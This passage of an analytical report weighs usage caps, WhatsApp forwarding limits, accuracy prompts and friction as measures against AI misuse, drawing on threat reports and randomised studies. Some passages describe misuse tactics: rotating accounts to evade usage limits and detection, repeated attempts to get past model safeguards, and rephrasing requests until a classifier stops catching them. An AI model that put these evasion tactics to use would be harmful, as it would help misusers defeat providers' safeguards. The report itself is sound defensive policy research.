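Much larger campaigns also fit under an ordinary cap. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which used a single Claude account to write or rewrite political stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If each article took 3,000 tokens, counting both the original story and the new version, all of them together would have cost $267.

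The number of articles is a poor guide to influence. Anthropic rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far material spreads beyond where it started. The French agency's network reached only Category Two, because Anthropic found few signs of real readers. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, also with one account, reached Category Four. A local radio station broadcast that operator's material every day, and other news outlets in the country picked it up. Halving the amount of text would probably have made little difference to either campaign.

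Anthropic reports that a propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. A script requested invented news in batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The known output, at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, comes to about 100 batches, or three to four per account. One paid account could have produced all of it for a few dollars. The operator may have used free accounts with low limits, or wanted spares in case Anthropic banned some.

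### Fraud and surveillance

Caps limit bulk fraud more if every victim gets newly written text. By the earlier estimate, $500 pays for 500,000 such messages, so a scammer who wanted to send 5 million in a month would need ten accounts or a higher limit.

Conversations use up the allowance faster. Suppose a romance scam takes 200 replies per victim, and the model processes 2,000 tokens of chat for each reply. Each victim would then take 400,000 tokens, or $4 at $10 per million, so a $500 cap would cover 125 victims a month. A gang talking to thousands of people would reach the cap quickly, but a fraudster with a few dozen victims would stay under it.

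Some criminals use a model to build a tool and then need the model much less. One ShinyHunters affiliate used Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment card records. Once such a shop works, each sale can go through without another query to Claude.

The same is true of surveillance. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant, built a system for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on models installed on local computers, so Anthropic's ban ended the subscriber's development work with Claude but not the surveillance. In Iran, a unit that Anthropic links to the security services used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Even if the model had read every tweet, the cost would have been about $78, assuming 50 tokens each.

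### Biological and chemical weapons

Someone planning a biological or chemical attack might need only a few good answers from a model, rather than messages to thousands of victims. The model's most valuable contribution might be to correct one mistake or explain why an experiment failed. Laboratory work takes weeks or months anyway, so waiting for a usage allowance to refill adds little delay. A cap can still help indirectly by limiting attempts to get past the model's safeguards, because the chance of success rises with the number of attempts.

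Researchers study this risk by measuring uplift, the difference in results between people who have a model and people who have only the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the research organisation RAND gave small teams seven weeks, and at most 80 hours of work per person, to plan an attack. Access to a model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were.

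In a shorter trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports less benefit in practical laboratory work. In its trial of 153 beginners between June and August 2025, 5.2% of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

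All three trials used models much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model would help. Their length still helps estimate how much use a real misuse might need. A RAND participant who sent a query every two minutes for all 80 hours would have sent 2,400 queries, fewer than the Start tier allows in one minute. At 4,000 tokens each, those queries would have cost $96.

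### Observed volumes and an ordinary cap

Illicit distillation needs answers in bulk by definition, but few other misuses do. The last column below applies the Start tier's limits to a single account.

| Type of misuse | Volume observed | Source | Would the cap bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Thousands of requests at the peak, several per second | Anthropic | Probably not the request limit; monthly cost unknown |
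| Break-in to a hardened test network | Median of 73.1 million tokens and $168 | Zorz | Not for the first two runs in a month |
| Large-scale search for software flaws (a defensive project) | $1.2 million for 948 flaws | OpenAI | Yes |
| Network of fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Anthropic | Probably not |
| Articles by fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles | The Record | No |
| Scam messages written for each victim | No measured volume; $500 would buy about 500,000 | Illustrative estimate | Only above that number |
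| Analysis of social media posts for surveillance | 155,216 tweets | Anthropic | Probably not |
| Planning a biological attack (a study) | At most 80 hours per person | RAND | No |

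## What did WhatsApp's forwarding limits achieve?

WhatsApp, a messaging app with more than two billion users, has repeatedly cut the number of chats a user can forward a message to at once. Like a usage cap on an AI model, the limit applies regardless of what the message contains, and researchers have had years to study it. The evidence suggests that the limits slowed the spread of messages, but it doesn't show how much misinformation or violence they prevented.

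| Period | Chats per forward | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 | |
| From July 2018 | 20, or 5 in India | Rumours and mob killings in India |
| From January 2019 | 5 worldwide | Results of the 2018 test, and false political content in Brazil |
| From April 2020 | 1 for messages already forwarded many times | A surge in forwarding during the Covid-19 pandemic |

The events in the table come mostly from *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, an article by researchers who monitored political groups on the app. WhatsApp's explanations for the limits varied. Its *More changes to forwarding* (2018) presented them as a way to keep the app a private messaging service, and explained the lower limit in India by noting that people there forwarded more than people in any other country. Later that year, Meta's *How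 WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* listed the limits among the company's measures against misinformation. In April 2020, WhatsApp acknowledged that heavy forwarding could help misinformation spread.

Each of these limits applies per forwarding action, so someone who has forwarded a message to five chats can select it again and pick five more. Reaching 100 chats took one action under the limit of 256, and takes 20 under the limit of five and 100 under the limit of one. The limits are therefore closer to friction than to a usage cap, because a patient person can still forward a message to all their contacts.

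### How the app counts messages it can't read

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read them, which means the company's servers can't compare messages to see which ones are spreading. WABetaInfo's *how forwarding works on whatsapp* explains that each message instead carries a hidden counter. It starts at zero, and the app adds one each time somebody forwards the message. When the counter reaches five, the recipient's app labels the message "Forwarded many times" and lets the recipient forward it to only one chat at a time. The counter doesn't record who wrote the message or who forwarded it.

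*Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Melo, 2022) points out that the counter measures the length of a chain of forwards, not the number of copies. Suppose one person in each chat forwards a message to five new chats. The first four steps produce 5, 25, 125 and 625 copies, so 780 copies exist before any has the "forwarded many times" label. The fifth step adds 3,125 labelled copies. If each recipient then forwards to one chat, the limit for labelled messages, the sixth step adds another 3,125 copies instead of 15,625. The strictest limit therefore slows a message only after it has already spread widely.

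By 2022 WhatsApp had added a rule for messages that someone has already forwarded once. A user can still send them to five chats, but only one of those can be a group, because a single forward to a group can reach hundreds of people. The rule applies much earlier in the chain.

### What the company measured

WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards worldwide by 25%. Later in April 2020, the company announced that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% after it introduced the one-chat limit.

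These are large changes in behaviour for a small change to an app. But both figures count all forwards, including prayers, jokes and clinic opening hours, and the company can't read the messages to sort them by type.

*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) draws on nearly 5.2 million messages sent in 5,953 groups from October 2023 to June 2024, donated by about 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. A professional fact-checker reviewed the 2,019 items from the first three months that had the "Forwarded many times" label, and classed 1,149 as normal, 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. Roughly a third of the classified items were harmful, and the rest were mostly things like greetings, adverts, religious messages and local news.

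Suppose the mix was similar in 2020, with 35 harmful items in every 100 highly forwarded ones. After a 70% fall, 30 items would remain. Depending on how many of those 30 were harmful, the limit could have removed anywhere from 5 to all 35 of the harmful items, and the company's figure would be the same. The 25% fall is even less informative, since most forwarded messages never get the label.

The counter also misses copies that people make without the forward button. If a user saves a video and sends it as a new message, recorded forwards fall, although just as many people see the video. And the one-chat limit began during an unusual surge in forwarding, part of which might have subsided without the limit.

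During WhatsApp's six-month test, users in India had a limit of five and users elsewhere had a limit of 20. The company could have produced better evidence by comparing how forwarding changed in the two groups, though India differs from other countries in many ways. When the test ended, WhatsApp announced that the limit had "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world", but gave no separate figures for India. The 25% fall it reported later was also a worldwide total.

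### A rumour as an epidemic

Outside researchers didn't have the company's data, so they used simulations. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) joined public political groups, which anyone with an invitation link can enter. They collected images from 60 days before to 15 days after national elections in three countries. The data covered 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, with 784,000 different images. The researchers treated two groups as connected if they shared a member.

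The researchers then treated a piece of misinformation as an infection. In their susceptible-exposed-infected model, every user is in one of three states:

- Susceptible users haven't received the message.
- Exposed users have received it in one of their groups but haven't shared it.
- Infected users have shared it.

The simulation starts with one infected user, chosen at random. That user sends the message to some of their groups, up to the forwarding limit, and everyone in those groups becomes exposed. In each round, exposed users have some probability of becoming infected and sharing the message in turn. This repeats until the message stops spreading or everyone has shared it. The researchers tried forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256, and sharing probabilities from 0.001 to 1.

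Lower limits delayed the spread but didn't prevent it. With a sharing probability of 0.1, a message could infect the whole network within about 60 rounds. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the delay. Its results section says limits can slow the spread about tenfold, whatever the sharing probability, while its conclusion says a limit of five can slow it by up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. A rumour that would otherwise spread in an hour would take 10 hours at the first figure and about four days at the second. Tenfold seems the safer figure because the results section ties it directly to the simulations. WhatsApp's reduction from 20 to 5 presumably had a smaller effect than the whole reduction from 256.

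The finding that nothing stops the message follows partly from the model's assumption that exposed users never lose interest. Under that assumption, anyone who has seen the message will eventually share it, even if the probability in each round is only one in a thousand. Real people usually ignore a message or share it soon after they see it.

Suppose people decide once whether to share a message, each forward reaches 20 new readers, and everyone who shares uses the full limit. With a limit of five, each person who shares exposes 100 others. The message dies out if fewer than 1% of them share it, because each sharer then produces less than one new sharer on average. The threshold is 0.25% with a limit of 20 and 5% with a limit of one. Under these assumptions, a forwarding limit can make a mildly interesting message die out, but a rumour that one reader in ten shares will spread under all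 three limits.

Melo and colleagues made their model more realistic by giving messages a limited lifetime. With a forwarding limit of five, a message that lasted 100 rounds still exposed more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds infected nearly everyone. They also replaced rounds with minutes, using the gaps between real posts of the same image. In India, where groups showed more automated, spam-like posting, 60% of users were exposed within 200 minutes in one version of the simulation. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to infect 80%.

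About 80% of the images in the real data disappeared within two days, so if a message's lifetime stayed the same, a tenfold delay could prevent many people from ever seeing it. Delay also gives fact-checkers time to respond. When Melo added a small probability that users would "recover", as they might after reading a correction, the message no longer reached the entire network. The 2019 paper also suggests delaying spread by temporarily disabling forwarding for suspicious users or content.

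In the simulation, a limit of five barely restricted most users, because they belonged to only one of the groups in the data. It mainly slowed the few who belonged to many, including some in India who had joined more than 300. This is desirable if those few drive the spread of misinformation, but they are also the most likely to learn a way around the limit.

All of this evidence concerns public political groups, but most WhatsApp conversations are private. The simulation also left out groups with no connection to the main network, which made up almost half of the Indonesian groups.

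### Copies that start again from zero

Getting around the counter takes no technical skill. A user can reset the count to zero by saving a picture to their phone and sending it as a new message. WhatsApp recognises a forwarded file by the address where its servers store the encrypted version, and a fresh upload gets a new address, so the company can't tell that the two files are the same.

Researchers inside a group can see the pictures shared there, so they can identify copies by calculating a fingerprint for each file. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. When WhatsApp had labelled some copies of a message "Forwarded many times", the study checked the other copies too, and found that 59% of all the copies lacked the label they should have had. People who received those unlabelled copies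 saw no sign that the message was viral, and their apps didn't apply the one-chat limit.

The 59% measures how much viral content the counter misses for any reason, so it is an upper bound on deliberate evasion among those copies. Even if nobody evades the limit, a copy lacks the label if it belongs to a short branch of the chain. Melo gives an example in which people share the same file 19 times, through several branches and new uploads, and only one copy gets the label. Some people who re-upload a file may not know there is a limit.

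Even the most popular material often lacked the label. Among files that appeared more than 100 times in Melo's data, 14% had no labeled copies, and only 31% had the label on more than half of their copies. Images were the least likely to have the label and audio recordings the most likely.

The limits didn't stop organised campaigns by people who were prepared to put in some work. Kansaon, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *From Fake News to Real Protests*, studied 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023, when all the limits in the table were in force. They found widespread coordination in the sharing of news messages, 26% of which came from misinformation sites. Coordinated accounts also helped to organise attacks and protests against the election result. The campaigns might have been larger without the limits, but the study couldn't test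 that.

WhatsApp also weakened the limits with other changes. It raised the maximum group size from 256 members to 1,024, so a user who forwards a new message to five full groups can now reach 5,120 people, as many as 20 full groups held under the old size limit. WhatsApp also introduced communities, which make it easier to share a message across several groups. *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* concludes that some of the restrictions ended up being mostly for appearances. That seems a little harsh, given that messages that have already been forwarded can go to only one group at a time.

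### Why a blind limit could still favour the truth

A forwarding limit can reduce false messages proportionally more than true ones, even though it ignores content. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2020) shows mathematically why. Messages can change each time they are passed on, as in the children's game of telephone. A limit that mostly removes messages that have been passed on many times therefore improves the average quality of those that remain.

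In the model, a fact is either true or false, and people relay reports about it. At each step a correct report may turn into an incorrect one or the reverse. Suppose a vaccine is safe, and each time somebody relays a message there is a 10% chance that "safe" becomes "dangerous" and a 3% chance that "dangerous" becomes "safe". The probability that a message is still correct falls as follows:

| Steps from the fact | Chance that the message is correct |
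|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 8 | 48% |
| 20 | 28% |

After many steps the chance settles at 23%, which depends only on the two error rates. Messages from far away then reveal almost nothing about the vaccine. Let *a* and *b* be the larger and smaller error rates. The distance at which messages become more likely to be false than true is

*T\** = log(½(1 − *b*/*a*)) / log(1 − *a* − *b*)

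With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.03, *T\** is about 7.5. A platform that blocked messages after seven steps would ensure that every message people received was more likely to be true than false. If the two error rates are equal, *T\** is infinite and no cap is needed.

A platform that can't track how far a message has travelled can limit breadth instead, meaning the number of people to whom each user forwards it. If *p* is the probability that a person passes a message on, true messages outnumber false ones on average only when breadth is below

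*d\** = (1 − 2*a*) / (*p*(1 − *a* − *b*))

With *p* = 0.2, the limit is 4.6 people, because the number of messages arriving from *t* steps away scales as (*dp*)ᵗ, where *d* is breadth. If *d* is 10, this number doubles with every step and distant messages far outnumber nearby ones, whereas if *d* is 4, it shrinks by a fifth with every step and nearby messages dominate.

The formula also shows when such a limit fails. If people pass on half of what they receive, *d\** drops to 1.8. If they pass on nearly everything, it drops below one, so even WhatsApp's strictest limit would be too loose. In the simulations, too, a limit on breadth worked worst for the messages that people were keenest to share.

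Jackson and colleagues cite WhatsApp's five-chat limit as an example of limiting breadth. The one-chat rule also takes depth into account, since it cuts breadth once a message has been forwarded a certain number of times. The researchers prefer a cap on depth where a platform can enforce one, because people then still hear from many nearby sources. WhatsApp's forwarding counter lets it partly enforce such a cap without reading messages, but only when people use the forward button.

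The argument's main weakness is the assumption that false messages start out true and get changed along the way, either by accident or by someone with an agenda. But a professional campaign can invent a story and post it directly in hundreds of groups. Each recipient is then one step from the source, so a cap on depth removes none of those copies. The model also measures the proportion of messages that are true, which a tighter cap can raise while leaving people with less information overall.

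Data from Liu and colleagues can help test whether harmful messages really travel further. The data show when a message arrived in each group but not which group it came from. Liu and colleagues reconstructed the most likely paths from the timing, then estimated each message's full spread by assuming that their data covered about 2% of groups. They describe the result as a tree in which each group passes the message to a number of others (the breadth) over a number of layers (the depth). The last column below is breadth raised to the power of depth, which approximates the number of groups in the final layer.

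| Type of message | Breadth | Depth | Groups in the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | 730 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | 670 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 560 |
| Other viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 | 380 |
| Messages the checker did not classify | 2.85 | 4.50 | 110 |

Small differences in breadth and depth multiply into large differences in reach. After accounting for group sizes, the researchers estimate that harmful messages reach almost twice as many people as other viral messages and about five times as many as normal ones.

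This moderately supports limits based on how a message spreads. Harmful and other viral messages differ in depth by just 2 to 3%. When the researchers tested their method on artificial data, its estimates of depth were off by 17 to 25% for messages that spread only briefly. The ranking stayed the same when they assumed their data covered anywhere from 1 to 5% of groups, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The types also overlap heavily, and most messages that trigger the strictest limit are harmless. WhatsApp's limits were already in place during the study, so the data can't show how far the same messages would have spread without them.

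The limits probably inconvenience ordinary users only slightly. Only about 1.4% of the messages in the Indian data had reached the threshold for the one-chat limit, and *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) reports around 1% in both India and Brazil. Most people could go for days without reaching the one-chat limit.

### What carries over to AI models

A forwarding limit slows the spread of existing messages, while a cap on an AI model limits how much someone can produce with it. If someone uses a model to write one convincing rumour, the cap won't slow its spread, which depends on the people who share it and the apps they use. A scam that needs a new message for every victim may involve no forwarding, so WhatsApp's limits would do little against it, but a cap on the model could reduce the number of victims.

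The effect of a forwarding limit also compounds with each round of forwarding, unlike that of a production cap. If everyone uses their full allowance, cutting the limit from 20 chats to 5 reduces the number of chats reached in the third round from 8,000 to 125, a factor of 64. Cutting an AI account's allowance to a quarter reduces its output by a factor of four at most. Even a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages would therefore be a poor guide to what a similar cut in AI usage limits might achieve.

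The experience with re-uploading is more relevant to AI usage caps. WhatsApp counts forwards within a particular chain, so people can reset the count by saving a picture and uploading it again, which starts a new chain. AI providers usually count usage by account, and people can get around that by opening another one. Opening an account takes more effort than re-uploading a picture, and how much more depends on what the provider requires at sign-up.

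AI providers can also measure the results better than WhatsApp can. WhatsApp can count forwards but can't see what they contain, while AI providers can usually check requests and answers with classifiers. They could give similar groups of accounts different caps and compare how many harmful requests succeed, which would tell them much more than a fall in total use would.

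## Do prompts, warnings and delays change what people do online?

Unlike a forwarding limit, a prompt leaves the choice with users, so it works only if some of them change their minds. In large randomised experiments, mostly on social media, prompts have usually had small effects. A typical prompt reduces the unwanted behaviour by about 3% to 10%, mainly among people who were acting carelessly or on impulse.

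Some people share false news without considering whether it is true, while others know it is false and want to cause trouble. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out that a reminder to think about accuracy can help careless people but should make little difference to those who already know a story is false. Someone who asks an AI model to write phishing emails also knows what they are doing, so results from careless users may not apply to them.

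### Pausing over a headline

*Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help* (Fazio, 2020) reports an experiment with 501 Americans recruited online. Participants saw 24 political headlines, half of them true, and rated how likely they would be to share each one, from 1 (not at all likely) to 6 (extremely likely). Before rating each headline, around half of the participants had to explain how they knew it was true or false. Participants who explained first gave false headlines an average rating of 1.79, compared with 2.11 among those who rated them straight away. Ratings of true headlines were almost the same in both groups.

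The difference of 0.32 points is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the proportion of people who said they were likely to share at least one false headline fell from 57% to 39%. The pause worked only about half as well for headlines participants had seen earlier in the experiment, which is a drawback if the aim is to stop rumours that people see repeatedly.

The experiment can't show whether the delay itself mattered, because writing an explanation also makes people check what they know and reminds them that accuracy is important. A countdown timer would only slow them down, so it might achieve less.

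Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline before asking which other headlines they would share. In one experiment published in 2021, people who did the rating task said they would share 34% of true headlines and 22% of false ones, compared with 33% and 28% among people who were not given the task.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, combined all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran from 2017 to 2020, including unpublished ones, with 26,863 participants. On average, the prompts cut people's intention to share false headlines by 10% and had no clear effect on true ones. The effect was largest for headlines that other people had rated as implausible, which suggests that the prompts mostly discouraged people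 from sharing stories they would have recognised as false if asked.

Prompts also work only if people notice them. In the experiments that included attention checks, about a third of participants failed most of the checks, and the prompts had no measurable effect on those participants. For everyone else, the effect lasted through the 20 to 30 headlines of a session with little sign of fading. The experiments ended there, so they don't show whether anyone remembered the prompt the next day.

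In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, the rating task nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines about the pandemic. When other researchers tried to repeat that result in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, they found no significant effect among the first 701 participants and a small one after adding another 882.

These experiments all measured what people said they would share, whereas *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) measured actual sharing, in randomised trials with 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users. The prompts were adverts that reminded people to think about accuracy. Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the chance of sharing any in the hour after the advert fell by 2.6%, meaning that 974 of every 1,000 who would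 otherwise have shared some still did. On Twitter, where users got three adverts a day for more than a week, the reduction was between 3.7% and 6.3%.

An effect measured over one hour should be treated with some caution. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports two trials in which 967,640 Twitter users saw either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people shared. They also found that counting posts over one hour, six hours or a day could produce statistically significant results in opposite directions. Much of the noise in these results arose because Twitter matched adverts to users imprecisely. The Facebook trial was also far larger, so its small effect is probably real, though how long it lasted is much less certain.

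### Second thoughts about an insult

The best evidence on prompts that interrupt an action comes from Twitter. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial that began in February 2021 with 219,052 users. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. A classifier scored replies as people tried to post them. If it flagged a reply as offensive, users in the treatment group saw their text again and could post, edit or delete it. Users in the control group posted as usual. Before the trial, human reviewers checked replies that would have triggered the prompt and judged 95% of them toxic.

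The table combines users' choices with the researchers' review of 100 edited replies.

| What happened | Out of 100 prompted replies |
|---|---|
| Posted unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled | 9 |
| Edited to be less offensive | 8 |
| Edited but equally offensive | 13 |
| Edited to be more offensive | About 1 |

About 17 prompts in 100 had the intended result. Some people edited their replies only to get past the filter, and 18% of the edits disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

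Over the six weeks, users in the treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Their total number of replies didn't fall, so the prompt apparently made people more polite. Other users also responded a little less offensively to the tweets that had triggered a prompt.

The overall reduction was much smaller than 17% partly because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. The control group's average implies about 679,000 offensive replies, but only 226,095 met all the conditions for a prompt. One condition was a limit of two prompts per user per day, so the most prolific offenders could post many insults without interruption. If prompts improve or prevent 17% of the replies they reach, and they reach a third of offensive replies, the total should fall by just under 6%, close to what Katsaros and colleagues measured.

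The prompt also had some effect on later behaviour. In the treatment group, 8,232 users wrote at least five replies that qualified for a prompt, 12.9% fewer than the 9,450 in the control group, although the paper's discussion gives the reduction as 20%.

But people got used to the prompt, an effect psychologists call habituation. They cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and fewer each time after, while the proportion they posted unchanged went up. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that some users may have started to reconsider before trying to post, which would leave fewer replies for the prompt to catch. The researchers still recommend changing the prompt's wording and design from time to time.

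People who often wrote offensive replies reacted to their first prompt much like everyone else. The cancellation rate for that prompt was 11% both for users who saw only one during the trial and for those who saw five or more. Not all frequent offenders are therefore determined to offend, and some may just lose their temper a lot. The trial did not measure whether people had planned to be rude.

### Read it first, or add a comment

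In June 2020 Twitter began asking some Android users who tried to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first (Fortune, 2020). According to the company's figures in TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*, people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before sharing it rose by 33%. Twitter planned to make the prompt smaller after its first appearance, reasoning that users would already have understood the message.

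Those figures show that people clicked on more articles, but not whether they read them or shared fewer false ones. Someone who wants to spread a false story can open it and share it anyway.

Around the US presidential election that November, Twitter tried a more intrusive prompt. When users pressed the retweet button to share somebody else's post, Twitter invited them to add a comment, which would make it a "quote tweet". They could still retweet without commenting. The Independent reported Twitter's finding that retweets fell by 23%, quote tweets rose by 26%, and the two combined fell by 20%.

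These percentages are consistent only if about 94 of every 100 shares had been plain retweets. On that basis, users posted roughly 22 fewer retweets for every 100 earlier shares and added fewer than two quote tweets. Quote tweets therefore replaced less than 10% of the lost retweets, and one extra tap reduced total sharing by a fifth.

Twitter had hoped the prompt would make people think more, rather than share less. It ended the experiment on 16 December 2020 because 45% of the additional quote tweets contained only one word (Twitter, 2020). The company acknowledged that the prompt had slowed the spread of misleading information by reducing sharing in general, but gave no evidence that sharing of false posts fell more than sharing of true ones.

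People behaved differently when they cared about a particular message. During the same election, Twitter disabled retweets on one of Donald Trump's posts that broke its rules. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter’s policy against election-related misinformation in action* found that retweets stopped abruptly, but that his supporters switched to quoting the post. They wanted to spread that specific post, while most people who saw the general prompt had no strong need to share what they were passing on.

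### Why friction may need a lesson

Reducing all sharing by a fifth is similar to a usage cap, because it removes good and bad posts alike. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation to study when friction could also improve what people share.

The simulation has 1,000 users, who each see the 15 most recent posts from the people they follow. Every post has a quality score and an engagement score between 0 and 1. Engagement represents how appealing the post looks, and it has no connection with quality. Low scores are more common than high ones, so the average new post has a quality of about 0.33. On each turn, a user publishes something new half the time. Otherwise, they try to share a post from their feed, as follows:

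1. With probability *f*, friction stops the user from sharing anything, and the simulation records that they have met a prompt.
2. If friction doesn't stop them, they normally pick a post with a probability proportional to its engagement score.
3. If they have met a prompt on an earlier turn, there is a probability *ℓ* that they have learned from it and pick by quality instead.

Suppose a feed contains two posts. A lurid rumour scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for quality, while a dull but accurate report scores 0.2 for engagement and 0.6 for quality. A user who picks by engagement shares the rumour 80% of the time, compared with 25% for a user who picks by quality.

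When users learned nothing (*ℓ* = 0), friction reduced the number of shares but left average quality unchanged, because it blocks posts at random. Setting *f* = 0.1 blocks only 5% of all turns. At that level, average quality rose to about 0.41 when users applied the lesson half the time and to about 0.47 when they always applied it.

More friction than that didn't help. A user with a 5% chance of seeing a prompt on each turn has a 90% chance of seeing at least one within 45 turns. In this model users learn the lesson from a single prompt, so later prompts mostly prevent them from sharing good posts.

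The simulation assumes that prompts teach people something, which a real experiment would need to test. It also keeps the value of *ℓ* constant over time, while users in Twitter's trial reacted less with each prompt. Every simulated user who learns to recognise quality also prefers it, but a professional propagandist might recognise a false story and choose it because it is false.

Jahn and colleagues proposed a field experiment in which users would have to answer a short quiz about a platform's rules before they could like or share a post. The quizzes would appear at random, so no classifier would have to judge the post. They noted that outsiders can't run such a trial on a large platform without the company's cooperation, and suggested using an imitation social network instead.

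### Warnings to people looking for forbidden material

Most of the people in these studies weren't trying to break the law. The closest parallel to someone making a harmful request of an AI model comes from research on child sexual abuse material. Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania and colleagues set up a decoy website that advertised "barely legal" pornography. They sent some visitors straight to the entrance and showed others a warning first, for example that the material might be illegal or that the police could trace them. Visitors who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter.

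The university also evaluated reThink, a chatbot on the UK version of Pornhub. When someone searched for terms linked to child abuse, the chatbot appeared and pointed them towards a confidential support service. Such searches declined while it was in use. But users weren't randomly assigned, so other changes could have contributed to the decline. People who stopped searching on Pornhub may also have looked elsewhere.

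A person who already knows that an action is wrong may not know that anyone is watching. If one of these warnings raises their estimate of the chance of getting caught, it gives them a new reason to stop, which a reminder about accuracy can't do. This should work best on people who are curious or undecided and have a lot to lose, and worst on a criminal who uses a stolen account from a country where the police won't act. Visitors to a site advertising legal pornography are probably closer to the first group.

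### Do prompts reach software?

Software carries out much of the heaviest AI misuse, with people checking on it only occasionally. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, compared how bots (accounts run by a program) and humans responded to Twitter's measures against misinformation. They collected tweets from US users between 2011 and 2021 about 81 false claims about cancer, such as that cannabis cures it. They used a classifier to pick out the tweets that supported the claims, then estimated which of the accounts were bots.

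They divided Twitter's measures into removal (such as suspending accounts), reduction (making posts or accounts less visible) and informing (such as warning labels and media literacy campaigns). They then tested whether the monthly numbers of accounts and posts changed after Twitter introduced each type.

| Measure | Start | Bot accounts | Bot posts | Human accounts and posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
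| Removal | February 2017 | Down 84% | Down 98% | No significant change |
| Reduction | June 2018 | Down 87% | Down 86% | No significant change |
| Informing | September 2020 | Down 72% | No significant change | No significant change |

Bot posts fell sharply after removal and reduction, but not significantly after Twitter introduced labels. Of the three measures, only labels depend on someone reading a message, so this is what one would expect if software ignores warnings. The fall in bot accounts after September 2020 is harder to explain. Karami and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that labels would help Twitter detect bots and make their operators more afraid of getting caught. Something else that changed in late 2020 could also have caused it.

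There is good reason to be cautious about the sizes of these effects, because the study compares periods before and after each measure without a control group. Multiplying the three reductions in bot accounts together implies that by the end of 2021, fewer than 1% of the bots that would otherwise have existed were left, which seems implausibly low. The researchers also couldn't score about a third of the accounts, including those that Twitter had suspended.

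The results also don't show that humans ignored Twitter's measures. The estimate for human accounts after the informing measures is compatible with anything from an 85% fall to an 86% rise, so the study could easily have missed a 6% reduction like the one Katsaros and colleagues found. The study also covered labels and campaigns as a group, so it offers only indirect evidence about prompts.

Programs that use the API bypass prompts in a chat app, and a programmer can automate any confirmation step. Delays do slow programs down, but they are easier to tolerate when no one is waiting. A five-second pause before each of 1,000 requests adds 83 minutes, which would bother someone making the requests by hand far more than someone who left an agent running overnight. In the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code, people checked in only briefly, so they would rarely have seen a prompt.

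### Prompts inside AI chatbots

Few published experiments test whether warnings, delays or confirmation steps inside an AI chatbot reduce misuse. Any estimate has to rely on evidence from other settings, such as Twitter, and the most useful question is how similar a person trying to misuse a chatbot is to someone tweeting in anger.

Some prompts, warnings and delays do change what people do online. A teenager who asks for a fake nude picture of a classmate, or someone who wants help writing a cruel message to a former partner, may be acting on impulse. The teenager may also not know that the picture is illegal, and a warning could tell them. If prompts worked as well as they did on Twitter, perhaps one such request in six would be cancelled or made milder. That would make a prompt worthwhile for a message the provider would otherwise have written, but refusing is plainly better for the picture.

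A scammer or hacker has already decided what to do and often uses software to do it. A prompt triggered by a classifier may help them by revealing which wordings the classifier catches. The Twitter users who put asterisks in their swear words were using a crude version of the tactic people use when they rephrase a forbidden request until a model answers it.

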